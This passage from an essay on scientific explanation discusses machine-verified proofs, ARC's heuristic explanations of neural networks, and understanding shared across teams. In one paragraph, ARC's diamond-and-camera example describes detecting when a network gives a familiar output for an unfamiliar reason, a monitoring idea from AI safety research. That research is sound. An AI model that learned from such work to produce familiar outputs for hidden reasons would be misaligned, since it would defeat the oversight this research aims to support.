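Tymoczko's worry about Simon has returned as well. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The Martians, however, couldn't examine how Simon reached his conclusions, whereas mathematicians can read the code of the kernel that checks a proof, even when people can no longer survey the proof itself. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel in several languages, so that one is unlikely to share another's bugs. Two of the programs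 that checked Alpöge's proof come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

The proof didn't need to be 17 million lines long. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. The other has about 300,000 because its makers wanted it to be readable. The version meant for readers is about four times as long as the shorter one, which is further evidence that a shorter text isn't always easier to follow.

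Other proofs have shrunk even more. OpenAI's October release included a proof that certain exceptions to the Riemann Hypothesis, called Landau–Siegel zeros, don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians, mostly with the help of AI, then posted simpler and simpler versions, including a three-page one by Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge. Barreto said the proof got shorter because he was looking for more elementary methods. These cases show that we shouldn't conclude from the length of the first known proof, or the first known derivation of a network's behaviour, that nothing shorter exists, though they don't show that every long proof has a short version.

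### Explanations written for algorithms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, has proposed *heuristic* explanations of neural networks, which nobody would have to read. These are ways of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, assuming that things are independent unless there is a known connection. If one unit is active on 10 per cent of pictures and another on 20 per cent, the default estimate is that both are active together on 2 per cent. The estimate goes up if both turn out to respond to fur. A proof, by contrast, would have to allow for the worst case at every step, which is why the short guarantees for small transformers were so weak.

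Since only a program would use such an explanation, it could be about as long as the network. One proposed use is to detect when a network gives a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason. In ARC's usual example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief has taken the diamond and taped a photograph of it over the lens, the AI makes the same prediction, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it, and a program checking for this could raise an alarm. Another use is to estimate the chance of failures so rare that ordinary testing would probably never produce one.

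This is very different from what the doctor wanted. A heuristic explanation might reveal that the network graded a mammogram in an abnormal way, but not what was abnormal about the grading. That could still be enough reason to send the mammogram to a radiologist.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining heuristic explanations precisely, finding specific enough explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a given output happened because of a given explanation. ARC is fairly hopeful about the definition and the checking, but has no simple reason to think that finding the explanations is feasible, and calls this the main technical risk.

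One difficulty is that a network's success depends partly on facts about the world. A network that predicts barking when its input contains a dog has weights that connect the two, but nothing in the weights explains why dogs bark. Researchers would like to separate what the network computes from the regularities in its data. According to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC plans to use a score that reflects how important it is to explain each thing, rather than draw a sharp line between the two. An algorithm would then build up the explanation bit by bit, using a fixed amount of computation. But the explanation may have gaps that nobody notices, because nobody reads it.

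ARC's programme also assumes that surprising behaviour has a reason. In 2025, Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, turned a version of this assumption into a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits. For example, a reversible circuit might turn each 30-bit string into a 30-bit string. There are 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten 0s, and if the outputs were random, about a thousand of these inputs would give outputs that also end in ten 0s. If none does, either that is an incredible coincidence or something about the circuit's design prevents it. Roughly, the conjecture is that for every circuit with this property there is a text, not enormously longer than the circuit, that a fast program can use to tell the circuit apart from nearly all random circuits. Like Lange's keypad, the conjecture concerns the distinction between reasons and coincidences, but here the reader is a computer and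 the reason may be as long as the circuit.

### When each person grasps only a part

Much of science falls between the two cases considered so far, an explanation that one reader can follow in full and one that nobody can follow at all. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof takes up thousands of journal pages. John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that a single physics paper could have 99 authors, none of whom could vouch for all of it.

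A proof is valid if each part is valid and the parts fit together, so a program with 67 megabytes of memory could check 389 terabytes of proof in parts. It is less clear that understanding can be divided this way. Suppose Ann knows only how to calculate the first hidden unit of the nine-parameter network, Ben knows only how to calculate the second, and Carla knows only that the output is the first value minus twice the second. For the input (1, 1), Ann passes on 2, Ben passes on 1 and Carla announces 0. Together they can work out the output for any input and predict the effect of changing a weight. But none of them knows that the network computes exclusive or, and they could keep giving correct answers without ever learning it.

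Erasmus and colleagues would say that the three together have a complete explanation of each output, however long the text is and even though nobody has read all of it. They can add that Ann, Ben and Carla each lack an understanding of the network. The keypad is a harder problem for them, because the sixteen divisions are a correct deduction that doesn't explain why the result holds. They could answer that a scientific explanation also needs a law, a cause or a mechanism, so examples from pure mathematics don't count. But they use a shorter proof of the four-colour theorem as an example of interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another.

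Unificationists can more easily accept an explanation whose parts are known by different people. Kitcher's explanatory store draws on everything that scientists accept at a given time, and no single scientist ever accepted or even knew all of it. On this view, the quality of an explanation depends on whether the specialists rely on the same few patterns. A hundred people who each apply a familiar method to a different case can together produce a highly unified explanation. If each of them needs a method that works nowhere else, the explanation is poor, and it would be just as poor if one person knew all of it.

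Pragmatists have to decide whether a team can be the user of an explanation. If it can, they need a reason not to count an engineer and a computer as a team too, since together they can answer any what-if question about the breast-density network. If only individuals count, large parts of modern science may explain nothing to anyone. De Regt's definition of intelligibility refers to groups of scientists, but he seems to have in mind people who each have the relevant skills. Perhaps the best solution is to require that at least one person can see how the parts fit together, even if they take the contents of each part on trust. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), offers something like this. It shows how the Riemann Hypothesis follows from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove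 outright. A reader can learn the outline of the argument and leave the rest to the Lean code for now.

Sullivan's question is whether good evidence connects a model to what it is supposed to explain. A division of labour does no harm if someone has tested each connection, but the connections are easy to overlook when each specialist is responsible for only one part. Her account concerns models of the world rather than proofs, but a similar problem has already occurred in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a written paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. But anyone who relied on the paper to understand the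 argument would have read a different proof from the one the computer checked.
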